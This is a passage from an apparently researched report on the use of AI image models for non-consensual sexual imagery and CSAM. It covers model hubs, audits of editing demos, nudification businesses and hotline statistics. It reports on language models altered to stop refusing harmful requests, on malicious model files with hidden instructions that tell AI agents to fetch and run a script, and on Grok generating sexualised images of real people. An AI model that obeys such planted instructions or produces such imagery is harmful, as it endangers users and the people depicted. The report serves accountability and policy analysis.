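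The archive depends on other companies for storage. Wang and colleagues traced 2,099 of its listings to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, in 942 repositories belonging to 424 accounts. More than a third of these repositories held over 100 model files each, and two held the same 9,982 files. Hugging Face is large enough to review 424 accounts, but doing so would affect only about a quarter of the archive's restricted listings, and the accounts' owners could open new ones or store the files elsewhere.

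### The ban on models of real people in May 2025

The second change was narrower but much stricter. In May 2025 Civitai banned all models made to reproduce a real person's likeness, whether or not the uploader advertised them for sexual images. It cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media predicted that the ban would make AI-generated NCII significantly harder to produce, "at least temporarily".

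Earlier that month, some users had already organised an effort on the chat service Discord to archive models, after Civitai indicated that payment pressure would force it to change its rules. They worked faster once Civitai announced the ban and gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models. In 2023, a user had similarly reported spending an hour downloading celebrity models because Civitai was enforcing new rules. Advance notice is fair to people who uploaded a model lawfully, but it also gives others time to copy the models before they are removed.

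404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced these copies in July. By then, Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Wagner and Cetinic, whose count of Civitai's models ended in 2024, gave the reporter a list of the deleted models. He searched the archivists' website for entries from the list and found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. That is about a tenth of the number deleted, and it excludes private copies and copies on other sites.

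The uploaders had given the files generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. But visitors to the archivists' website could enter a model's old name, its former address or the file's hash, and get sample images and a link to the copy on Hugging Face. A moderator who read only the Hugging Face pages would have had little reason to suspect these files.

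Hash matching could have found them, however, because they were unaltered copies that people could look up by their original hashes. Civitai could have given Hugging Face the hashes of everything it deleted, and Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share information this way. Uploaders would probably respond by altering the files slightly, but they would have to alter thousands of models and then update the archive's index.

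### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face didn't reply to 404 Media's requests for comment. The models were still online more than a week after 404 Media's report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer also found a model openly intended for sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. It had been on the site for almost five months, longer than either of Civitai's changes had been in place, so the ban can't explain everything journalists found on Hugging Face that summer.

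A Hugging Face spokeswoman said that staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report it. Shortly before publication, Transformer sent the company the addresses of the models it had reviewed. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some of them. Others were still available, including a video model of the same actress, with a description that referred to a film released when she was 15. The accounts responsible for many of the uploads were also still open.

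Nobody has published a full timeline of the removals, but in this case a general press report led to no visible action for over a week, while a list of specific addresses quickly led to some. A system that depends on such lists leaves most of the searching to journalists and victims. The problem continued after that summer, and in June 2026 Transformer published another report, which Stokel-Walker links to, about nudification tools on Hugging Face that targeted senior American politicians.

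A difference in rules may explain part of the delay. Hugging Face's 2023 list restricted content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented", which could have covered any model of a real person. But by July 2025, 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly prohibited such models. The policy did ban sexual content created without consent, but a model of a face produces sexual images only if someone asks for them. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* describes consent to how people's identities are represented as one of the policy's aims, which fits poorly with the lack of an explicit ban on these models.

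The written rules don't seem to have changed since. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists a policy dated 10 April 2025 in *Hugging Face Content Policy* and had recorded no change by 21 October 2026. The policy still bans non-consensual sexual content and all sexual content involving minors, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Another clause, apparently written for Australian users, requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that a model is used to generate child abuse material.

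### Whether fewer people made abusive images

It is unknown whether Civitai's ban reduced total use of these models. The studies of banned forums could count the same users' posts before and after a move. No one has published comparable figures for people making images with Civitai's models, most of which users could run at home.

The ban probably reduced use of the banned models somewhat. Before it, anyone browsing a popular website could find a model of a celebrity, with sample pictures. Afterwards, they had to know about the archive. Civitai also let people generate images on its own service, so users without a suitable computer lost an easy way to use the banned models. These obstacles would matter most to casual users.

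Committed users clearly found the copies, since nearly all the sexual models linked on the 4chan board studied in 2026 were available through one archive. But we can't tell from those links how many people stopped looking after the ban, because people who gave up wouldn't have left any links.

Download totals also don't show whether people moved to the archive in large numbers. The archive's listings averaged about 23,000 downloads each, compared with about 1,500 for the restricted models on Civitai, but the listings are copies of pages on other hubs, and their download totals may have been copied too.

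Even a measured fall in use would be hard to attribute to the ban, because within the same few weeks the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act and the best-known deepfake site closed. The most useful evidence would be Civitai's records of downloads and image generation before and after the ban, and Hugging Face's download records for the files that users re-uploaded there. With these records, researchers could at least compare the public downloads lost on Civitai with those gained on Hugging Face.

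### Language models without safeguards

Hugging Face also hosts many language models that people have altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. Stokel-Walker reports in *Transformer* that in July 2026 more than 6,500 models had tags indicating such changes, and that many were still there in November. The site has over 3 million models, so these are about 0.2% of the total. The tags are the uploaders' own claims, and some of the models may still refuse certain requests.

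In early October Hugging Face removed one of these models, a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that model and not others. The same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards to users who accepted conditions, and claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other developers openly advertised models for offensive security work, and the makers of one said it had produced working ransomware in tests.

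Hugging Face's policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as well as content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. People disagree about when a general model becomes one designed for attacks. The developer of a program for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the resulting model is just "an answering machine". Someone might want such a model for security research, fiction or questions that the original model refused unnecessarily.

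The original model's abilities also matter. Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. Removing a model's restrictions can therefore make it more useful to an attacker without teaching it anything about hacking.

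A hub could draw the line in at least three places. The table applies each rule to GLM-5.3 and to two versions without safeguards.

| What the hub bans | Version advertised for cyberattacks | Same version with a neutral name | Original GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models advertised for attacks | Goes | Stays | Stays |
| Models altered to stop refusing | Goes | Goes, if the hub detects the change | Stays |
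| Models able to write working attacks | Goes | Goes, if the hub tests it | Goes, if the hub tests it |

A ban on advertising is consistent with the October removal, but not with Hugging Face's decision to leave similar models online. Such a ban is easy to enforce and makes a ready-made attack tool harder to find. But an uploader can get around it by choosing a less conspicuous name, as the people who copied Civitai's models did.

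A ban on models altered to stop refusing would cover thousands of listings, including many that people use lawfully. To enforce it against disguised models, a hub would have to send each one a set of harmful requests and count the refusals. This would take computing power and staff time but, unlike testing an image model for CSAM, it wouldn't require producing illegal images. A ban based on what a model can do would go furthest, removing the original model too, along with its benefits to people who use it for ordinary work.

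Experts disagree about whether the altered models are worth the risk. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but says that offering the finished models to everyone is different. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the article, adds that Woodward considers such models useful to people investigating security flaws, and that Arditi would like developers to allow some customisation without removing every safeguard. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks.

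GitHub had a similar argument in 2021, when it removed code that showed how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Hackers were already exploiting the flaws widely. Security researchers objected that publishing such code is normal once a fix is available, and some suspected GitHub of protecting Microsoft, its owner. GitHub first proposed to ban tools that supported active attacks. After consulting users, it narrowed the rule to cases where attackers used GitHub's own servers to deliver malicious software. The narrower rule would do little to prevent misuse of language models, because an attacker can download a model and use it without contacting the hub again.

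Wang and colleagues found a role-play program on GitHub that combined an image model for sexual pictures with a language model whose safeguards had been removed. One of the program's characters was a 17-year-old girl. The researchers didn't report that anyone had used the program to make CSAM, but the combination could create that risk even if each model were legal on its own.

Hubs face an easier decision when a file attacks the person who downloads it, because a moderator can identify a trojan by examining the file and does not have to guess what users will do with it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) describes five repositories with malicious model files, several of them advertised as having no safeguards. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents fetch and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all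 five by 29 November 2026, but an identical copy of one file was still available that day from Ollama, another service that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads.

Hugging Face may soon make these decisions under a new owner. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, promised that the hub would stay open to models from every developer and said that Nvidia could help improve its safety, but he announced no new content rules. The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

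## Tests of hosted image tools and of the businesses around them

Hugging Face also runs models for its visitors. Its users build small web demos called Spaces, which anyone can try in a browser, and by July 2026 the site had about 1.5 million of them. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit by the non-profit AI Forensics, notes that people who make sexual deepfakes typically use a remote service instead of running a model at home. The server's owner can therefore still check what they do.

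### What AI Forensics found on Hugging Face

On 25 June 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked demos for each of 14 kinds of generative task. They had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the code of the demos that produced images or video and look for any check on what users sent or received. Senator Maggie Hassan wrote in a letter to Hugging Face, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), that the review covered nearly 500 demos. About 3% of them, or roughly 15, checked the finished images, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures.

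Reading a demo's code can miss safeguards, because the demo may pass requests to another company's service that has its own filters, or the model itself may refuse. The researchers therefore also tested the models behind the top image-editing demos in Hugging Face's default ranking. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and a short, undisguised request to undress the person. Seven of the nine models complied.

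The researchers chose these nine editing tools by Hugging Face's relevance ranking, which may not match use, though Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, describes them as the nine most used on the site. Nine is also too few to estimate the share of all editing demos that would comply. But the test shows that someone who started at the top of the list would soon have found one that complied.

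To learn what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing demos and recorded the requests for a week. The demos always returned an error message instead of an image. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They classified these with Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model that can read both text and images. The published percentages have different denominators, so the table converts each one to an approximate number of requests.

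| Type of request | Published share | Approximate number | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 | 73% |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of the row above | 622 | 58% |
| Sexual and aimed at a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 | 4.9% |
| Showing a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all requests | 39 | 3.6% |

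*Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), a later technical note from AI Forensics, gives a different figure for minors, "up to 4.5% of cases", without saying what the cases are. The figure comes to about 49 if it means all requests, close to the 53 in the table, or about 36 if it means only sexual requests. On the audit's figures, roughly one request in 20 was a sexual request aimed at a minor. That number is small enough that a few dozen mistakes about age could change it greatly, and although the researchers checked some of Gemma's classifications by hand, they didn't publish an error rate.

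The main result is less sensitive to such mistakes. Sexual requests would have been a minority only if nearly a third of those classed as sexual were misclassified.

The researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, to protect users' privacy, so they couldn't tell whether the requests came from a thousand people or from a few dozen persistent ones. Someone who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, and removing duplicates wouldn't necessarily have caught that. The researchers also couldn't tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

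Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise their demos for sexual images. It is a reasonable lower bound for demos that are advertised that way, but not for image-editing demos in general, because a new demo with no reputation may attract people who are trying one tool after another, while people with ordinary photographs to edit may stay with a tool they know. The 73% is good evidence that an unadvertised editing demo can quickly attract many abusive requests, but it is not an estimate of how people use Hugging Face as a whole.

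The experiment also raised an ethical problem, because the researchers offered a tool that didn't work and studied what people tried to do with it. They told users not to upload personal information or pictures they had no right to use, and they informed Hugging Face of the results before publishing them.

The site's text pages can help abusers too. Bouchaud and Semenzin found user-written comparisons that scored undressing services on cost and on how well they preserved a person's face. AI Forensics' web summary, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), says Hugging Face is helping users "compare, benchmark and optimize" such tools. The full audit is more careful. It criticises the company's moderation but doesn't call the company the source of the tools.

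### Whether Hugging Face could check its demos

According to Hassan's letter, which relies on reporting by *WIRED*, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform wasn't technically possible. Hassan asked whether the company had tried, and how many demos it had found and removed. Loupia reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the audit to regulators and the police.

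The technical objection is plausible for 1.5 million demos that run their authors' own code, but weaker for the much smaller group that edits photographs. Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83% of the 55 editing demos then trending on the site used Gradio, a framework that generally lets other software send requests to a demo automatically. They used this to build a prototype that finds demos able to undress people. Such testing would let Hugging Face find the worst demos without waiting for complaints, though it is not the same as filtering every request, since a demo's author could change it after the test.

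Developers can also screen prompts themselves with Hugging Face's *ncii-guard-v02*, a small classifier that flags editing prompts seeking NCII. According to the notes for a related Hugging Face tool, *ncii-light-guard-v01*, editing models have become better at preserving a person's identity, and the EU and others are introducing rules that require such guardrails. Using these classifiers is optional, and in June none of the demos that AI Forensics reviewed screened prompts.

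A filter can also be too narrow. Civitai began blocking prompts on its own image generator that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. Journalists who tested the filter for 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML introduce radical new measures to stop abuse* found that it blocked some well-known names, but the generator still made sexual images of other celebrities. A list of names would be even less useful for editing demos, where the user uploads a photograph and doesn't have to name anyone. In Bouchaud and Faddoul's experiment, 96% of the requests for NCII concerned people who weren't public figures.

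### Grok's image editing

In the last days of 2025, people similarly misused a closed model, the version of xAI's Grok that ran on the social network X, to make non-consensual images. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

A full day at the peak hourly rate would produce about 186,000 images, but the actual total can't be worked out from the peak because the other hours may have been much quieter. "Sexualised" can cover pictures of people in revealing clothes as well as nudes. The peak figure counts images, whereas AI Forensics counted requests that produced nothing, so comparing the two can't show which service people misused more.

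Some of the images showed minors. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called this "illegal" and "disgusting" on 5 January 2026, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission takes very seriously sexual deepfakes of minors*.

According to the British online-safety charity SWGfL, X then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and that only paying subscribers could create or edit images. SWGfL welcomed the changes but objected that they came after the abuse had happened.

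The announcement alone doesn't show how far misuse fell. Requiring a subscription deters people who won't pay and links each request to a payment, but a determined user can subscribe. The ban on revealing clothing is more direct but may not cover everything people want. For example, some users of the AI Forensics demos asked for women in sexualised poses with their clothes on. To measure the effect, researchers would need to count Grok's images the same way before and after the change and look for the same users on other services.

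The table compares Grok with three other hosted tools.

| Hosted tool | Weights | Checks around the model | What people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, 2022 | Closed | Checks on prompts and uploads, and staff review | No known large-scale use for NCII |
| Grok, late December 2025 | Closed | Edits of real people into revealing clothing still allowed | Up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour |
| Popular demos on Hugging Face, June 2026 | Mainly open | Output checks on about 3%, no prompt checks | Seven of nine top editing models complied |
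| Civitai's generator after its first name filter | Open | Some celebrity names blocked with sexual terms | Sexual images of other celebrities |

Grok shows that keeping the weights closed doesn't prevent large-scale abuse when the host permits it. DALL-E 2's weights were also closed, but it had much stricter checks and filtered training data. None of the four combined an open-weight model with strict checks, so the comparison can't show how well a careful host could control one. It suggests that when people use a model through a server, the host's decisions matter at least as much as whether the weights are open.

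Open weights matter more once the host decides to act. X could change Grok's rules for everyone who used it there, and users had no copy of the old version to go back to. But if Hugging Face closes a demo, its author can run the same model on another company's server.

### Twenty nudification websites

Some people build businesses on those other servers. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) studied 20 websites that sell undressed versions of uploaded photographs in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. They found the sites through lists from campaign groups and articles recommending such tools, then went through each site's pages in July 2024 as a customer would. They recorded what the sites advertised, not what they produced, because they considered it unethical to upload anyone's picture, even a stock photograph.

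Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Nine also offered to place the person in a sexual scene. Half of the sites mentioned that users needed the pictured person's consent, but three of these did so only in their terms of service, and none verified it. Seven required the pictured person to be an adult, but stated this only in their terms of service. Six never asked users to confirm their own age.

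On their cheapest paid plans, the 19 automated sites charged an average of $0.31 an image, with prices from $0.06 to $1. The remaining site charged $20 for a person to do the work with AI tools. Eight sites let users try the undressing feature for free but blurred the result or covered it with a large watermark to get them to pay for a clean copy. By the time Indicator published *AI nudifiers pivot to video*, a growing number of these services could also turn a single photograph into a short explicit video.

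Many of the sites mentioned building their tools on open-source models. Gibson and colleagues suggest that developers could restrict access to models with a high risk of misuse or track what others build with them. Neither measure would affect sites that already have a copy of the model.

A site still needs to find customers and collect payment. The table shows how many of the 20 sites used each kind of help with this.

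| Service or partner | Sites using it |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency payments | 17 |
| PayPal | 8 |
| Credit cards | 7 |
| Apple Wallet | 3 |
| Sign-in with a Google account | 12 |
| Sign-in with a Discord account | 4 |
| Sign-in with an Apple account | 3 |
| Affiliates paid for bringing in new customers | 8 |
| Resale of the site's model to other businesses | 5 |

The six sites that disclosed their affiliates' share paid them 25–50% of the revenue from the customers they brought in, close to what the programs behind email spam paid their advertisers. Five sites, which may overlap with those six, gave ordinary users two or three free images for each new customer, so users who made images also had a reason to recruit others.

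Resale makes it harder to judge how many independent businesses there are. Five sites let other businesses send pictures to their model through a programming interface and sell the results under their own name. Access cost between $20 and $299, and the most expensive option included a manager and a marketing plan. Cutting off a supplier could stop several websites at once, while the supplier would keep running if only a reseller's website were closed. Gibson and colleagues didn't trace which websites used which suppliers.

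People who publish models also earn money from them. Wang and colleagues found 1,393 outside links on the pages of 5,405 restricted models, and 43% of the links led to sites that sell subscriptions, memberships or individual files. Developers sold images, prompts, better versions of their models and custom training. One page selling adapters and images recorded more than 3,000 payments. Most of the models in the study concern lawful adult material or copyrighted characters, so these sales do not measure the trade in NCII.

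### What happened when suppliers withdrew

Payment companies seem to have the most influence over these businesses, though less than they had over the spam-advertised shops. Five of the 20 sites took only cryptocurrency. The other 15 took ordinary payment methods such as PayPal and cards, some exclusively. Four sites offered discounts of 10–20% for paying in cryptocurrency, which suggests that many customers wouldn't choose it otherwise. All the sites that took cryptocurrency (Gibson and colleagues count 17 in their results and 16 in their discussion) used companies that handle such payments for merchants, and those companies could refuse them too.

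Gibson and colleagues observed each site at one point in time, so they couldn't measure what happened to customers when a payment company left. Four of the 24 sites on their original list had gone offline before the final visits, but the study doesn't establish why. Civitai's payment processor suspended service in response to non-consensual content at about the time Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn, authorities stepping in*. Requests for deepfakes and replies to them still remained available on the site. It is unknown whether use fell after the suspension or the ban.

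Withdrawing a sign-in service would probably achieve less. Google's sign-in makes it quicker to open an account, but the sites also let people register by email, and on four sites a user could start making images without logging in. Gibson and colleagues identify sign-in providers as a possible chokepoint but did not test what happens when one withdraws. By withdrawing, a provider could still remove a convenience that 12 of the 20 sites relied on, with little effect on lawful users.

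App stores and advertising networks matter because sellers need new customers. Indicator reports that nudification services reach customers through Apple, Google, Meta, Telegram and X, and treats this as a continuing failure six years after such tools became a public concern. But the services' continued access to these platforms doesn't show that removing an app or advertisement has no effect. To measure the effect, researchers would need visitor or sales figures from before and after a removal, and would have to check whether the seller returned under another name.

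The best-documented withdrawal by an infrastructure supplier closed the largest deepfake site in May 2025, but activity on the other sites that researchers followed did not fall. The closed site mainly published finished videos, so its closure is weak evidence about what would happen to a business that makes images for customers. Such a business could move its web pages to another host, but it would also need computers able to run the model.

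Digital Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action* reports that a company behind three widely used nudification services cut off access from Australia after a warning from eSafety, the country's online-safety regulator. The regulator had been concerned about cases involving school students. The block makes the services harder to reach, although a VPN may get around it. The withdrawal shows that the company responded to pressure, but showing that fewer Australians made such images would also require measuring their use of other services.

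### Paid services that run restricted models

Inference services sell access to many models through a programming interface, so people and businesses don't have to run the models themselves. Wang and colleagues searched the catalogues of two such services for the names and identifiers of the 23,947 restricted models they had found on hubs. They found 3,930 of them (about 16%), with 3,928 on one service and two on the other.

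The difference shows how much a service's choice of models can matter, but two companies are too few to describe the market. Wang and colleagues also searched only the catalogues and didn't report testing the services' output. A service could list a model and still block some requests or images.

About 70% of the 3,930 models advertised sexualised poses or camera angles, 45% copied protected characters or other intellectual property, and 32% advertised explicit anatomy or fetishes. These groups overlap. Only 202 models had more than 10,000 downloads on the hubs they came from, so most models in the catalogue were fairly obscure, and a customer might otherwise have had to find and install them.

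Neither company discloses how often customers use these models, so the 3,930 listings could account for a large share of their business or almost none of it. The number also leaves out people who rent a computer and install a model themselves. Wang and colleagues found 163 restricted models whose pages linked to cloud services where users could run them.

Wang and colleagues recommend that inference services screen models before listing them, apply their own safeguards when customers use them, and record where each model came from. These records could be useful immediately, since 59% of the listed models came from Civitai and 39% from the archive. If Civitai shared its list of banned models, a service could drop the archived models that appear on it.

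## What hotline reports count and what they miss

Companies that sell access to image models seldom disclose how often customers misuse them, but American companies that find CSAM on their services have to report it to NCMEC. NCMEC's British counterpart, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), relies on tips from the public and on its own analysts' searches. Politicians and journalists often quote both hotlines' totals as measures of how much AI-generated CSAM exists, although the totals depend heavily on who was looking and where.

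### How a report reaches NCMEC

NCMEC's CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, according to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Companies sent 21,181,300 of them and members of the public sent 170,193, less than 1%. Federal law requires American companies to report suspected CSAM, online enticement of children and child sex trafficking once they become aware of it. More than 2,000 companies have registered to make reports, including some foreign companies that registered voluntarily. Only about 300 sent any in 2025, and five of those sent more than three-quarters of the total.

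A report describes a suspected incident and can contain many files or none, so the number of reports isn't a count of images, victims or offenders. Companies attached 29.4 million images to their reports in 2025, but only 48% were unique, because one widely shared picture can lead to many reports. Some companies' totals, such as OpenAI's, also include supplements to earlier reports.

The law doesn't specify what a report must contain (The Washington Times, 2026). NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it gives the police enough to act on, which usually means details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if it has too little detail or concerns an image that has gone viral. In 2025, more than 10% of companies' reports had too little information to establish where the offence happened. For a dozen companies, including xAI and the chatbot maker Character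 Technologies, this was true of more than half their reports, although NCMEC says xAI's reports improved in early 2026. A hosted service can keep a log of its users, but the log helps the police only if the company passes on its contents.

### What the 1.5 million AI-related reports contained

NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI in 2023. It received 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's web page *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 total by subject. The last row of the table is the 2025 total minus the sum of the published categories.

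| What the report concerned | Reports | Evidence that someone made a new image |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million | None |
| Other companies' finds in training data | More than 12,000 | None |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | More than 7,000 | Yes, though not always by the user reported |
| Users uploading a file and writing a prompt to try to generate CSAM | More than 30,000 | An attempt, which may have failed |
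| Users applying AI to a CSAM file, with no text prompt | More than 145,000 | Unclear |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | More than 3,000 | None |
| A link to AI, but too little detail to tell what it was | More than 133,000 | Unknown |
| Not itemised | About 70,000 | Unknown |

The 70,000 is approximate because NCMEC rounded the totals. These reports probably also had too little detail to classify. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) describes an index by Childlight, a child-safety research institute, that counts more than 200,000 reports where NCMEC couldn't determine AI's role. The 70,000 and the 133,000 add up to about 203,000, which is consistent with that count.

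Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain. NCMEC says more than 182,000 of these involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" CSAM with AI, a figure that combines the third, fourth and fifth rows. About 80% of the 182,000 come from the fifth row, the hardest to interpret. NCMEC describes these as reports of people using AI "to engage or alter a CSAM file without text prompts included". This could mean the user wrote no prompt or the company left the prompt out of its report. Either way, the person had a CSAM file, but the description doesn't establish that the AI tool produced another one.

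Just over 7,000 reports, or about 2% of the 400,000, fall into the category that most clearly concerns finished AI-made material. The true number of such cases may be higher, since some of the 200,000 unclassified reports may belong there too. But the 1.5 million total is not evidence that people made anywhere near 1.5 million abusive images.

### Amazon's scans and the "Generative AI" checkbox

For about six months, many people took hotline reports as evidence of a surge in AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet, and the press release for a Senate bill later cited the article as evidence of an alarming rise in such material.

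In January 2026, Bloomberg found that Amazon's reports came from scanning data it had gathered to train AI models and comparing the files with hashes of known CSAM (republished in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*). An Amazon spokesperson said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, said that NCMEC could do nothing with the reports because Amazon had provided almost no information about where the files came from.

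The day Bloomberg's article appeared, Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, wrote to NCMEC to complain about its reporting form. Her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". According to the form's technical documentation, a company should tick it for a file it believes is AI-generated. But companies also ticked it when they found known CSAM in training data, when a user asked for CSAM in a text prompt, and when a user uploaded an existing abuse image to an AI tool. A company could explain what it meant in a text box, but didn't have to.

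Pfefferkorn and her colleagues had interviewed NCMEC's staff in February 2025, so she knew they had been aware of the ambiguity months before the newspaper article. She argued that NCMEC should have explained the figures and should now redesign the form. NCMEC replied that it had begun modernising its systems, which would take several years and allow more detailed reporting. But it said that even the best form depends on what companies choose to enter, and that Amazon had provided neither the files nor their hashes.

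A separate box for training data would have prevented most of the confusion, since Amazon could have ticked it automatically. But it wouldn't have revealed that nearly all of the files Amazon reported weren't CSAM.

Amazon later had people review the 1,098,047 files it had reported from training data. They confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and judged the other 1,093,671 (99.6%) to be false alarms, and Amazon retracted those reports. The company had told Bloomberg that it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" for how close two hashes must be to count as a match. A loose threshold misses less CSAM but flags many innocent pictures.

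Amazon says it scanned billions of files, so even a low flagging rate produced many false alarms. If it scanned 2 billion, it flagged only about one in 1,800, but real CSAM was so rare in the data that there were about 250 false alarms for every true match.

A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, because discarding a million harmless pictures does little harm to a model. It makes much less sense for hotline reports, where each false alarm can take up an investigator's time. Amazon treated the two tasks as one. It has since given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed files. It says it improved its detection in 2026 and will include more usable information in future reports.

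The published totals rose 22-fold from 2024 to 2025, but without Amazon's reports the 2025 total is only about six times the 2024 one. That comparison may understate the growth, because the 2024 total may still include Amazon's reports. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division sent 30,759 reports that year. If all of those were among the 67,000, the rest of the industry's reports rose about 11-fold. Pfefferkorn concluded from McNulty's remarks that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". This fits the 7,000 reports of people generating or possessing such material, but not the 400,000 reports that didn't come from Amazon's scans. NCMEC published its breakdown in *The Work Never Stops* (2026), two months after her letter.

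Many companies make the opposite mistake and fail to mark AI-generated files. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 of the images and videos in CyberTipline reports as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the reports had marked just over 11,000. The staff's count is a better guide to how much AI-generated material NCMEC received, but it depends on their ability to recognise such material, and it counts files rather than victims. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children it describes as direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025.

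### How the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The IWF takes reports from the public and is one of the few hotlines legally allowed to search for CSAM on its own initiative. Its analysts assess whether each item is illegal under British law. This makes its confirmed figures more reliable than counts of unreviewed company reports, though they cover only what the public and the analysts find.

An IWF report usually covers one web page, which can hold any number of files. In the first half of 2025, IWF analysts recorded 210 pages with AI-generated material and found 1,286 videos on them, according to The Japan Times. One long forum thread can therefore add hundreds of items to the annual total but count as only one report.

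The table shows the IWF's figures for AI-generated material realistic enough for British law to treat it like a photograph. They come from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, except the 2024 figures for all items and still images, which come from subtracting the 2025 total from the IWF's two-year total of 15,036.

| Realistic AI-generated CSAM | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
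| Reports | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| All images and videos | 7,007 | 8,029 | Up 15% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | Down 34% |

The video figures could be quoted to show an explosion, and the still-image figures to play down the problem. The combined total rose by about 14%, according to IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). The average reported page contained about 36 files in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so the number of pages grew much faster than the number of files.

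AI-generated material remains a small part of the IWF's work. Its analysts recorded 449,298 images of child sexual abuse in 2025, of which 4,586, or about 1%, were AI-generated, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Realistic AI material appeared in 491 reports, about 0.16% of the 312,030 confirmed reports cited in The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

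The true share is probably higher, because analysts can't always tell when an image is AI-generated. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) says its analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata (information stored in the file, such as the software that produced it) indicates it. Euronews (2026) also lists visible mistakes in the picture and a victim's statement that it is fake. Visible mistakes have become less useful as models have improved, and the IWF's chief executive says her experts can often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and that the event never happened. If an image has no metadata and shows a child they don't know, analysts are likely to record it as a photograph. The recorded share could therefore fall while the true share rises if generated images become more realistic.

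### Why the number of videos rose so much

The IWF gives two main explanations for the jump from 13 videos to 3,443. The first is that its totals depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. If analysts learn of a forum where people share AI videos and spend a week recording them, the count goes up even if the videos have been there for months.

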